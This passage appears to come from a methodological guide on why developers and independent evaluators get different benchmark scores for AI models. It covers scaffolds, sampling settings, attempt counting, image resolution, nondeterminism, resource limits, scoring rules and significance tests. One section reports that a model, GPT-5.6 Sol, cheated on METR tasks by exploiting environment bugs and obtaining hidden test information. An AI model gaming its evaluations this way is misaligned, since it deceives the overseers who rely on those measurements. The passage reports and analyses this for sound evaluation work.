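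When the map-reduce scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies of the model answered an open-ended question instead. Gringras found that this change of format alone can move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points, partly because testers have to mark the two formats differently. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that the scaffold made the models less safe.

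The average also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no fixed correction for the scaffold could have made both scores right. Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold separately, which is sensible but expensive. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models, which is a weakness of the study, but the average still fell when that model was excluded.

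### A swap test

The most direct way to find out whether scaffolds explain a disagreement is for each side to run the other's. Suppose that the developer and the evaluator from the opening example have already agreed on the checkpoint, the tasks and the settings, and that the developer still gets 74% and the evaluator 62%. Each now runs both scaffolds:

| | Developer's scaffold | Evaluator's scaffold |
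|---|---|---|
| Developer runs it | 74% | 63% |
| Evaluator runs it | 73% | 62% |

These invented results would show that the scaffold causes most of the gap. Changing the scaffold moves the score by 11 points, whoever runs the test, while changing the tester moves it by only one. If the developer instead got about 74% with both scaffolds and the evaluator about 62% with both, the scaffold would not explain the gap, and the two sides should look again at the model version, the safeguards and the host.

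A third, more awkward outcome is that the evaluator runs the developer's scaffold and gets only 65%, while the developer gets 74% with the same code. The scaffold may depend on something the evaluator doesn't have, such as an API feature that is off by default or the model's complete reasoning text. Both sides should then compare what the model received at the same step of the same task, because an average score won't show what is missing. OpenAI found the missing reasoning by examining individual games, and Gringras found the missing answer options by checking what each copy of the model had received.

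OpenAI and ARC Prize together carried out most of a swap test. OpenAI compared both setups for Sol on the public games. ARC Prize ran both setups for Astra on the semi-private games, but for Sol, it published only the standard setup's result on those games. Running Sol with OpenAI's settings on the semi-private games would have answered the question that started the dispute.

For ARC-AGI-3, anyone can do part of this work. ARC Prize publishes its testing program, which outsiders can run with a standalone copy of the code and an access key, and OpenAI's settings are documented features of its API. However, Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize releases results for individual games only from the public set. A developer can therefore check those 25 games one by one, but ARC Prize has to run the developer's scaffold on the private games.

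Many developers' scaffolds aren't public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the internal scaffold behind o3-mini's 61% on SWE-bench Verified. A developer that wants others to accept such a score can lend the scaffold to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator can then search it for hints about the benchmark and try it on tasks its builders have never seen.

Both sides should freeze their scaffolds before the swap, so that neither can tune its own after seeing the other's results. They should also run the test at two or more effort levels, because the scaffold's effect can vary with effort. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the scaffold made a 36-point difference at max effort, less than half its effect at low effort. If the scaffold turns out to be the cause, the next runs can test each of its features separately. For Sol, one run would use only retained reasoning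 and another only compaction.

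## Comparing sampling settings, computing budgets and input resolution

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, compared two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They found that the reports used different scaffolds, but still couldn't decide which score to cite. They then checked what twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose, and found that only two fully described the settings used to run the models. The paper that introduced SWE-bench, for example, named the sampling method but not the test date or the software that ran the open-weight model. A single person scored the papers, so another scorer might judge the borderline cases differently.

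### Temperature, token limit and reasoning effort

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at 0 the model always picks the more likely one.

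The effect of temperature depends on the model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several programming agents ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight model, solved 31.4% at its developers' suggested temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its suggested 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within chance. An evaluator who set every model to 0 to treat them equally would have cut DeepSWE-preview's score by about a third and left Devstral-2's almost unchanged.

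The token limit usually covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer. If a tester doesn't set a limit, closed APIs apply their own defaults. Raising the limit adds cost without improving the answer when a model repeats part of its response until it runs out of tokens, which Epoch AI occasionally saw.

A model writes more before it answers at high reasoning effort, so a tester who raises the effort without raising the token limit may get a lower score. The effect of raising the effort can also depend on the scaffold, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Each developer defines "high" for its own models, so testers comparing budgets should compare the number of tokens used as well as the effort setting.

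### Several attempts at one task

For *k* independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the pass@k calculation from task 41 becomes

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

A task that the model solves 25% of the time has a 1 − 0.75⁴ chance of falling within four tries, or 68%.

This formula works for a single task but can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average score. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold its developers had trained it with, solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The model solved some problems almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts helped much less than the formula predicts. Converting a published single-attempt average into a five-attempt score therefore requires the results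 for each task.

With those results, the conversion is simple. Suppose a tester has recorded *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded, and wants the chance of success within *k* attempts, where *k* is no larger than *n*. The standard estimate, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021, is

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and *k* = 4, there are 210 possible groups and 35 contain only failures, so the estimate is 83%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For the stricter rule that all *k* attempts must succeed, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

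The standard estimate is correct on average. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into the first formula instead gives 76%. This method's results are too low on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

A tester can also combine attempts by majority vote, as OpenAI may have done for o3 on FrontierMath. Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 42, and a model's five attempts give 42, 42, 17, 96 and 8. The vote picks 42, so the model gets the full point although only two attempts were right. If the attempts instead give 42, 42, 17, 17 and 17, the vote picks 17 and the model gets nothing. Voting therefore raises the score on problems where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it on problems where the model keeps making the same mistake.

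Voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a customer who can pay for 64 attempts can do it too. A pass@k result is useful to a customer only if they have a way to recognise a successful attempt, such as a set of software tests. But voting works only if a program can tell which answers match. This is possible for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two correct repairs of a web server may have no line of code in common.

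Some reports give only the best of several runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, describes an expense claim task on which a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs. Qwen's results varied so much that its best run wasn't reproducible, which the two best scores don't show.

### The Grok 3 charts

The best-known dispute over attempts began in February 2025, when xAI announced its Grok 3 models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition held days earlier. The text labelled the score "cons@64", short for "consensus at 64", a majority vote over 64 attempts. But xAI compared the result with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, and an OpenAI employee objected. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a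 subject of controversy* gives the numbers:

| | Single attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | Not given |

Both Grok models appear to beat o3-mini when their scores use the vote, but o3-mini beats both on single attempts. The two Grok models also switch order, so the rule for combining attempts affected even the comparison between xAI's own models. The right-hand column would be a fair comparison if it included o3-mini's score with a 64-attempt vote.

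Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix thought this only partly true. OpenAI had also compared scores from voting over many attempts with single-attempt scores, but it gave the advantage of voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini still won. Such a comparison is informative when the model with fewer attempts wins, but a win for the model with 64 attempts may be due entirely to the extra attempts.

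xAI had published the single-attempt scores as well, so readers could correct the comparison themselves. Nor does the dispute show that the Grok models were weak. On the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on a programming benchmark, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort even in its usual mode, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*.

A similar comparison came with Grok 4 in July 2025. According to Scientific American, xAI also offered Grok 4 Heavy, which had multiple agents and research tools, for $300 a month instead of $30. On Humanity's Last Exam, xAI reported 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Heavy, next to 26.9% and 24.9% for rival models with tools. This time the winner was the same without Heavy, since Grok 4 with tools was almost 12 points ahead of the better rival. Running several agents added almost 6 points to Heavy's lead. Independent tests of the ordinary model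 on mathematics competitions found a smaller advance. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives it a combined score of 88%, against 85% for the previous best models.

### How much of an image reaches the model

In tests with images, input resolution can also differ, because the evaluator's software or the developer's API may shrink or crop an image before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the company's API automatically shrinks large screenshots. For the Claude 4.6 models, the limit is 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. Anthropic raised the limit for Opus 4.7 to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or about 3.75 million in total.

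ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark in which a model has to find the right button or menu in professional software, has screenshots of up to 5120×2880 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026). Suppose one of them contains a menu label with letters 20 pixels high. The table shows approximately what is left of it:

| Processing | Image the model receives | Share of the pixels | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
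| None | 5120×2880 | 100% | 20 pixels |
| Opus 4.7 limit | 2576×1449 | 25% | 10 pixels |
| Claude 4.6 limit | 1456×819 | 8% | 6 pixels |
| Fitted into a 1024×1024 frame | 1024×576 | 4% | 4 pixels |

At a height of four pixels, many letters look alike, and reasoning can't restore the lost detail. The last row is a real case. *What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (2025) scaled every image to 1024×1024 pixels, padding where necessary to keep the proportions, so that all models would get the same input at a reasonable cost. Scaling images this way removes the advantage of a model that accepts larger ones. Sending the original file to both Opus 4.7 and an older Claude model gives them different inputs, and part of any improvement may come from Opus 4.7's higher resolution limit.

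Shrinking a screenshot can also make a correct click miss. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the API reduces a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819, although the limit on the longer side alone would allow 1568×882. Suppose a button is 1,800 pixels from the left edge of the original, which puts it at 1,365 in the reduced image. If the model gives that position and the scaffold converts it back as if the reduced image were 1,568 pixels wide, the click lands at 1,671. That is 129 pixels off, so the benchmark records a failure even though the model found the button.

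OpenAI's API lets users choose how much image detail to keep, and rejects images that are still too large after processing. The *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000×6000 image sent to GPT-5.6, which divides images into small square patches. At the "original" setting, the image needs 35,344 patches, more than the limit of 30,000, so the API returns an error. At "high", the API shrinks the image to 2,500 patches. A tester using "original" would therefore record an error, while a tester using "high" would record an answer based on a much coarser image.

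Pola, in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.5 at different image detail settings on MMMU-Pro Vision, a benchmark of questions with images. The model scored 65.2% at low detail and 79.0% at the automatic setting. Low detail also cost more per question, because the model wrote 1.6 times as much reasoning to make up for the blurred images. A tester who compared only reasoning effort and tokens might miss that the image setting caused both the longer reasoning and the lower score.

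Developers sometimes report scores from tests in which the model gets a second, closer look at part of the screen. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), MAI-UI, a model trained to operate software, scored 67.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without this zoom and 73.5% with it. The report compares the higher score with those of Gemini 3 Pro and other models and concludes that MAI-UI outperformed them, which is fair only if the others had a similar aid. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) states that its model scored 76.6% "without zoom-in". The comparable MAI-UI score is therefore 67.9%, which makes the newer model's lead almost 9 points rather than 3.

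So far, differences in image resolution don't seem to have caused a public dispute between a developer and an outside evaluator, though gaps of this size easily could. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using small images, as *PointerBench* (2026) does with every screenshot fixed at 1024×768. Its results therefore don't measure how well a model performs on a large monitor, a limitation stated in the paper.

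Video has the same problem when software drops frames. If an interface takes one frame per second from a clip recorded at 30 frames per second, the model receives 60 of the 1,800 frames in a minute. An error message that stays on the screen for a fifth of a second has only a 20% chance of appearing in any of them. For a video test, both sides should compare how many frames the model received and how the software chose them.

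### Why identical settings still give different answers

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

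Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. From that word on, the model was continuing a different text in each run. This can happen even at a temperature of 0, which many testers choose because they expect identical answers.

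The order of additions depends partly on how many requests the server processes together in a batch, which varies with how busy the service is. An evaluator's result can therefore change with the number of other customers online. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Willison, 2025) quotes research by the AI company Thinking Machines, which identified varying batch size as the main cause of nondeterminism. Thinking Machines published code that removes the effect and ran a small open-weight model with it, but an evaluator can't install that code on a developer's servers.

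Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy across the twelve had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, but only about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The AIME variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers. However, that format doubles the memory and time a model needs, so few hosts will use it for ordinary customers.

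Agents have more opportunities to diverge because each action changes what they see next. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores from ten identical runs on 500 programming problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread. The practical remedy is to average repeated runs, which also show whether a gap is larger than ordinary variation. A 17-point gap between two single runs on that many problems would need another explanation.

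### Time and memory limits

The tester also decides how fast the agent's computer is, how much memory it has and when to stop the run. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied these limits on Terminal-Bench and found that more than half of all failed attempts ended because time ran out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI.

The time limit also explained much of the apparent effect of the scaffold. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in the neutral scaffold Terminus 2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap almost closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 had mainly made the models slower. Comparing the scaffolds at a single time limit would not have shown this, so developers and outside evaluators should repeat the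 comparison with a longer limit.

Extra time doesn't help every model equally. Some smaller open-weight models solved more tasks as the time limit rose but then levelled off well below the best models, so most of their remaining failures were not due to lack of time. The most useful result is therefore a curve of scores at several time limits. A buyer who needs quick answers can look at the scores for short limits. Scores for long limits matter more in a test of cyberattack skills, because an attacker may be able to wait.

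Memory limits cause similar problems. Terminal-Bench's task writers based the limits on their own use, and some were so tight that even the reference solution reached them. The systems that run the tasks also enforce memory limits differently, so the same nominal limit can have different effects. Buchanan and colleagues cite a report by the Chinese developer Z.ai that repairing the tasks' computing environments alone changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points, and measurements by Anthropic that show infrastructure alone shifting scores on programming tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it had guaranteed each task the specified resources and allowed up to three times as much.

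A tester also needs a rule for runs that exhaust the memory. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make programs run faster. If an agent causes its run to exhaust the memory, the benchmark scores whatever the agent had submitted by then. Another tester might discard such runs as technical faults and get a higher score. The paper also lists the processor model, the four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GiB of memory per task, and the eight-hour limit, which is enough detail for someone else to rent a similar machine.

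### What existing records can settle

The effect of some of these differences can be measured without a new test. In the opening example, the developer scored 78% by counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, whereas the evaluator made one attempt. The developer has the results of all 300 attempts. If 222 of them succeeded, its single-attempt score is 74%, and the rule for combining attempts accounts for 4 points of the 17-point gap between the two scores.

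| Difference | What the records can show |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and rule for combining them | The score under either rule, if the tester saved every attempt |
| Token or time limit | The score at any lower limit, but not at a higher one |
| Temperature or reasoning effort | Nothing beyond the settings used, so one side has to rerun the test |
| Image size or number of video frames | What the model received, if the software logged it |
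| Batching and hardware | How much the score varied between repeated runs |

The calculation in the second row works because a model that finished a task within 50,000 tokens under a limit of 100,000 would usually also have finished it under a limit of 50,000. An agent that knows its limit may pace itself differently, so its recalculated score is only an estimate. The side with the higher limit and more attempts should do these calculations, because it can use its records to reproduce the other side's conditions, while the other side can't do the reverse.

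## Comparing the task sets and scoring rules

Two testers could publish different scores from identical model outputs if they count different tasks, accept different answers as correct, or average the results differently.

### Three estimates from one set of attempts

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, each of which a model usually attempts eight times. Every attempt either passes or fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step: METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert would need. A simplified version of the curve is

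*chance of success = h / (h + t)*

where *t* is the human's time and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. METR also estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which this version holds fixed.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In some attempts, for example, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

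| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts one task eight times, succeeds without cheating three times, succeeds by cheating three times and fails twice. Its success rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR excludes those attempts, and 75% if they count as successes.

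On long tasks, such differences greatly change the time horizon. Under the simplified formula, a model's time horizon is about 11 hours if it succeeds in 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and 304 hours if it succeeds in 95%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates for Sol are extrapolations. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

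All three treatments have drawbacks. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting refusals as failures understated Claude Fable 5's ability in a similar way. Counting cheating as success gives credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

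The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had produced and shared.

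Testers can also disagree about which attempts were cheating. NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. OpenAI (2025) used a narrower definition when it tested o3 with web browsing. It marked an attempt as incorrect if the model had found a page whose main purpose was to give the answer to that exact question, but allowed answers found in a textbook or paper. Under NIST's definition, using the textbook might also count as cheating if the evaluator had meant the model to work out the answer.

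### Missing tasks and new editions

OpenAI's scores for o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified leave out 23 of the 500 problems. The score on the full set would have been

*(477 × reported score + number of the 23 solved) / 500*

In the system card, OpenAI reports a score of 71% for the helpful-only version of o3. The model's score on all 500 problems would be 67.7% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 72.3% if it solved them all. Omitting them therefore raised the score by at most 3.3 points or lowered it by at most 1.3. If an outside evaluator ran all 500 problems and got 60%, most of the 11-point gap would need another explanation.

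Leaving out problems probably changes scores by less than the worst case. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 problems, which could change a score by up to 3.2 points. But GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% with those problems and 59.8% without them. This result is only a rough guide to the effect of OpenAI's omissions, because the 23 problems OpenAI leaves out may be harder or easier than Epoch's 16.

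Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for testing on part of a benchmark without saying so, or without explaining how the tester chose that part. Testers usually do this to reduce cost, since the original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. OpenAI did disclose its omissions. For a slightly earlier model, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists the 23 omitted problems by name and says that the model's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if they all counted as failures. With such a list, an evaluator can recalculate its own score on the same problems. OpenAI's 477 problems and Epoch's 484 have at least 461 in common.

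Two testers can also use different versions of a benchmark under the same name. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. Someone who compared an old Epoch score with a new one would credit the model with some of the gain that came from the upgrade.

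OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found flawed tests or descriptions in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also says that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Unless Vals AI had repaired or removed flawed problems from the 500-problem benchmark, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. That fits OpenAI's concern about contamination, because a model that has seen a problem before can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions.

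### Averaging by question or by subject

Many benchmarks cover several subjects with different numbers of questions. A tester can average over all the questions, which gives large subjects more weight, or calculate a score for each subject and then average those. Suppose a benchmark has 1,500 questions on law and 100 on anatomy:

| | Law | Anatomy | Average by question | Average by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
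| Model A | 50% | 90% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 60.6% | 65% |

Model B leads by 8 points if every question counts equally, but Model A leads by 5 if every subject does. Both averages are legitimate. The average by question estimates performance on a random question from the benchmark, while the average by subject is better for judging breadth.

The same choice comes up in agent tests. METR groups its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. If every task counted equally, the largest family would have 20 times the influence of the smallest.

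*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) found that Meta averaged results in these two ways in two of its own documents about Llama 3.1 70B. This is one of 37 discrepancies in the paper's catalogue, of which 22 concern task scores, 9 costs or token counts, and 6 timing.

### Reading the answers

The best-known case in the catalogue is LLaMA-65B, an early open-weight model from Meta. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the model scored 63.7% with Berkeley's evaluation code and 48.8% with another program, lm-evaluation-harness. The weights were identical, but the two programs used different prompts and extracted answers differently. Since neither set of prompts and outputs was public, outsiders couldn't tell how much each difference contributed to the 14.9-point gap.

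The catalogue also includes larger gaps between developers' scores and those on an outside leaderboard. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's developer reported a score about 22 points above the leaderboard's. For Llama 3.1 70B the gap was about 18.5 points, and Meta obtained its score by letting the model reason step by step.

Masters and colleagues describe the 37 cases as differences in reporting on "fixed evidence", but by their own classification, only five compare the same outputs or requests, and four of those concern costs or token counts. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that scores for the same model can differ widely, but weaker evidence that the scoring rules cause the differences.

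Answer extraction alone can change a model's score by several points. Many scoring programs search a reply for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: C". If the model writes "the third option is correct", the program finds no match and marks the reply wrong. On GPQA, OpenAI used a second model to read the replies instead. This raised GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54% but changed GPT-4.1's by less than a point. OpenAI's comparison table lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, apparently from the pattern search, and GPT-4.1 at 66.3%. If the table used the second model's readings for both, GPT-4.1's lead would be about 12 points instead of 20.

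### Model graders

When answers are too varied for a simple program to mark, testers often use another model to grade them. OpenAI did this with MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation. It found that the default grader, GPT-4o, often marked replies incorrectly. Switching the grader to o3-mini raised GPT-4.1's score from 38.3% to 46.2% and GPT-4o's from 27.8% to 39.9%.

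OpenAI published scores from both graders but advertised GPT-4.1's 10.5-point lead under the default one. The lead was 6.3 points under the grader that OpenAI considered more accurate. But the default grader matched the public leaderboard, so an outside evaluator could reasonably have chosen either grader.

Masters and colleagues tested the effect of scoring rules more directly by marking saved outputs again under different rules:

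| Benchmark | What changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | Marking program | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | Answer extraction | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | Grader | 4.2 points |
| tau-bench (simulated customer service) | Checking the final database or the model's actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Beating the median entrant or winning gold | 20.9 points |

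The effect was largest on long tasks, because testers have more choices about what counts as success. In tau-bench, a model may enter the right booking in the database through unexpected steps. It passes if the grader checks the database, but may fail if the grader compares its steps with a list of expected ones. The choice of grading method reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Extraction had only a small effect on GPQA, but evaluators can't safely ignore it on multiple-choice tests, because OpenAI found an 8-point effect for GPT-4o. The MLE-Bench figures, 34.2% and 13.3%, measure different things, and they would mislead a reader only if a report called one of them the "pass rate" without defining a pass.

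### Errors and empty answers

Testers can count software crashes and requests that a host rejects as failures, or leave them out. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for testing and training models. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score, and most dropped at least some of these runs without showing how many.

OpenAI's system card for o3 uses the name pass@1 for two scoring rules. For models before o3-mini, which ran in the Agentless scaffold, OpenAI averaged only the attempts that produced a repair, and counted a problem as failed if all five attempts were empty. For newer models, it averaged over four attempts in an internal scaffold, and says errors made little difference there. Suppose five attempts at a problem give two correct repairs, one wrong repair and two empty answers. The older rule gives 2 out of 3, or 67%, while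 a plain average over all five gives 40%.

Scoring rules explain only part of most gaps. In two public SWE-bench Verified results for the same version of GPT-4o, the Agentless scaffold scored 15.6 points higher than the SWE-agent scaffold. SWE-agent submitted no answer for 50 of the 500 problems, compared with 4 for Agentless. Leaving out the missing answers reduced the gap to 13.3 points, so the way they were scored accounted for 2.3 points.

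### Exchanging outputs and rescoring them

To measure the effect of the scoring rules, the two sides can exchange their saved outputs and each rescore the other's. In the opening example, the developer's single-attempt score was 74%, and the evaluator got 61% on an edition with six replaced tasks and a stricter scoring rule. The two sides first limit the comparison to the 94 tasks that both editions contain. Suppose they get these results:

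| | Developer's scoring rule | Evaluator's scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's outputs | 75% | 70% |
| Evaluator's outputs | 67% | 62% |

The gap is still 13 points on the shared tasks, so the six replaced tasks explain almost none of it. The stricter scoring rule lowers the score by 5 points on either side's outputs. The other 8 points come from differences between the outputs, and the two sides have to check whether the checkpoint, safeguards, host, scaffold or settings caused them.

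If one side's score changes much more than the other's, the scoring program may be unable to read the format that the other side's scaffold produces. The two sides can check this by reading the answers whose marks changed. There are often few enough of these to read. On BrowseComp, the four graders that Masters and colleagues compared disagreed on only 274 of 5,064 answers.

Rescoring doesn't require running the tested model again, so it makes sense to do it before swapping scaffolds. Both sides need the changed files to grade a software repair and the full transcript to judge whether a model cheated, so a list of passes and failures is not enough. *Rollout Cards* proposes a record format that would preserve the transcript. If the grader is a model, both sides should also agree on its exact version and prompt, and have it grade a sample twice to see how much its verdicts vary.

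The exchange can't correct for differences that arose while the model was working. In tau-bench, for instance, another model plays the customer. When OpenAI used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o in that role, GPT-4.1's score on the retail tasks rose from 68.0% to 73.6%. The two simulated customers would have written different messages, so rescoring the old conversations can't reproduce the new result.

For a case like GPT-5.6 Sol's, the two sides can independently label the same transcripts as honest or cheating, then calculate the time horizon from each set of labels under each of METR's three treatments. If the estimates differ under the same treatment, the two sides labeled some attempts differently, and they can settle those disagreements by reading the attempts together.

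## Testing whether the gap exceeds chance and finding its cause

A model rarely gets exactly the same score twice, even with the same settings. If a gap remains after two testers have compared everything they can on paper, they should check whether chance could have produced it before they pay for new runs.

### The standard error of a score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this variation. If every answer is either right or wrong, it is

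*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true average. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

For two independent scores, the test divides the gap by its own standard error:

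*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)*

Statisticians usually call a gap significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the two tests didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap that large in only 1 of 20 comparisons. Two gaps from earlier sections come out very differently:

| | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | o3 on FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80% and 74% | 25% and 10% |
| Questions | 198 and 198 | 180 and 290 |
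| Standard errors | 2.8 and 3.1 points | 3.2 and 1.8 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| How often chance alone would produce it | About 1 time in 6 | About 1 time in 20,000 |

Chance could easily explain the gap between the gpt-oss scores, especially since they are the highest and lowest of Epoch AI's averages, and the highest and lowest scores in a set lie further apart than a typical pair.

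Chance can't explain the gap in the o3 dispute, but the test doesn't reveal the cause. The formula treats both sets of problems as random samples from one pool, whereas OpenAI and Epoch used editions with different content. It also assumes that the two scores are independent, that one answer doesn't affect the chance of getting another right, and that neither side picked its score from several. The editions probably share many problems, so the o3 scores aren't fully independent.

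### Comparing results task by task

If both sides ran the same tasks, they can do a stronger test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exam results. If one student gets 60% on last year's exam and another gets 50% on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the 10-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the first student is better.

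In the opening example, the developer scored 70% and the evaluator 62% on their 94 shared tasks under the evaluator's scoring rule. If each side ran each task once, the developer's run passed 66 tasks and the evaluator's passed 58. The test for independent scores gives a standard error of 6.9 points, so the gap is only 1.2 standard errors.

A paired comparison ignores the tasks that both sides passed or both failed. If only the developer passed *b* tasks and only the evaluator passed *c*, the standard error of the gap is

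*√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n*

The same gap can be significant or not, depending on how many tasks had different results:

| Only the developer passed | Only the evaluator passed | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.5 points | 3.6 points | 2.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 8.5 points | 6.0 points | 1.4 |

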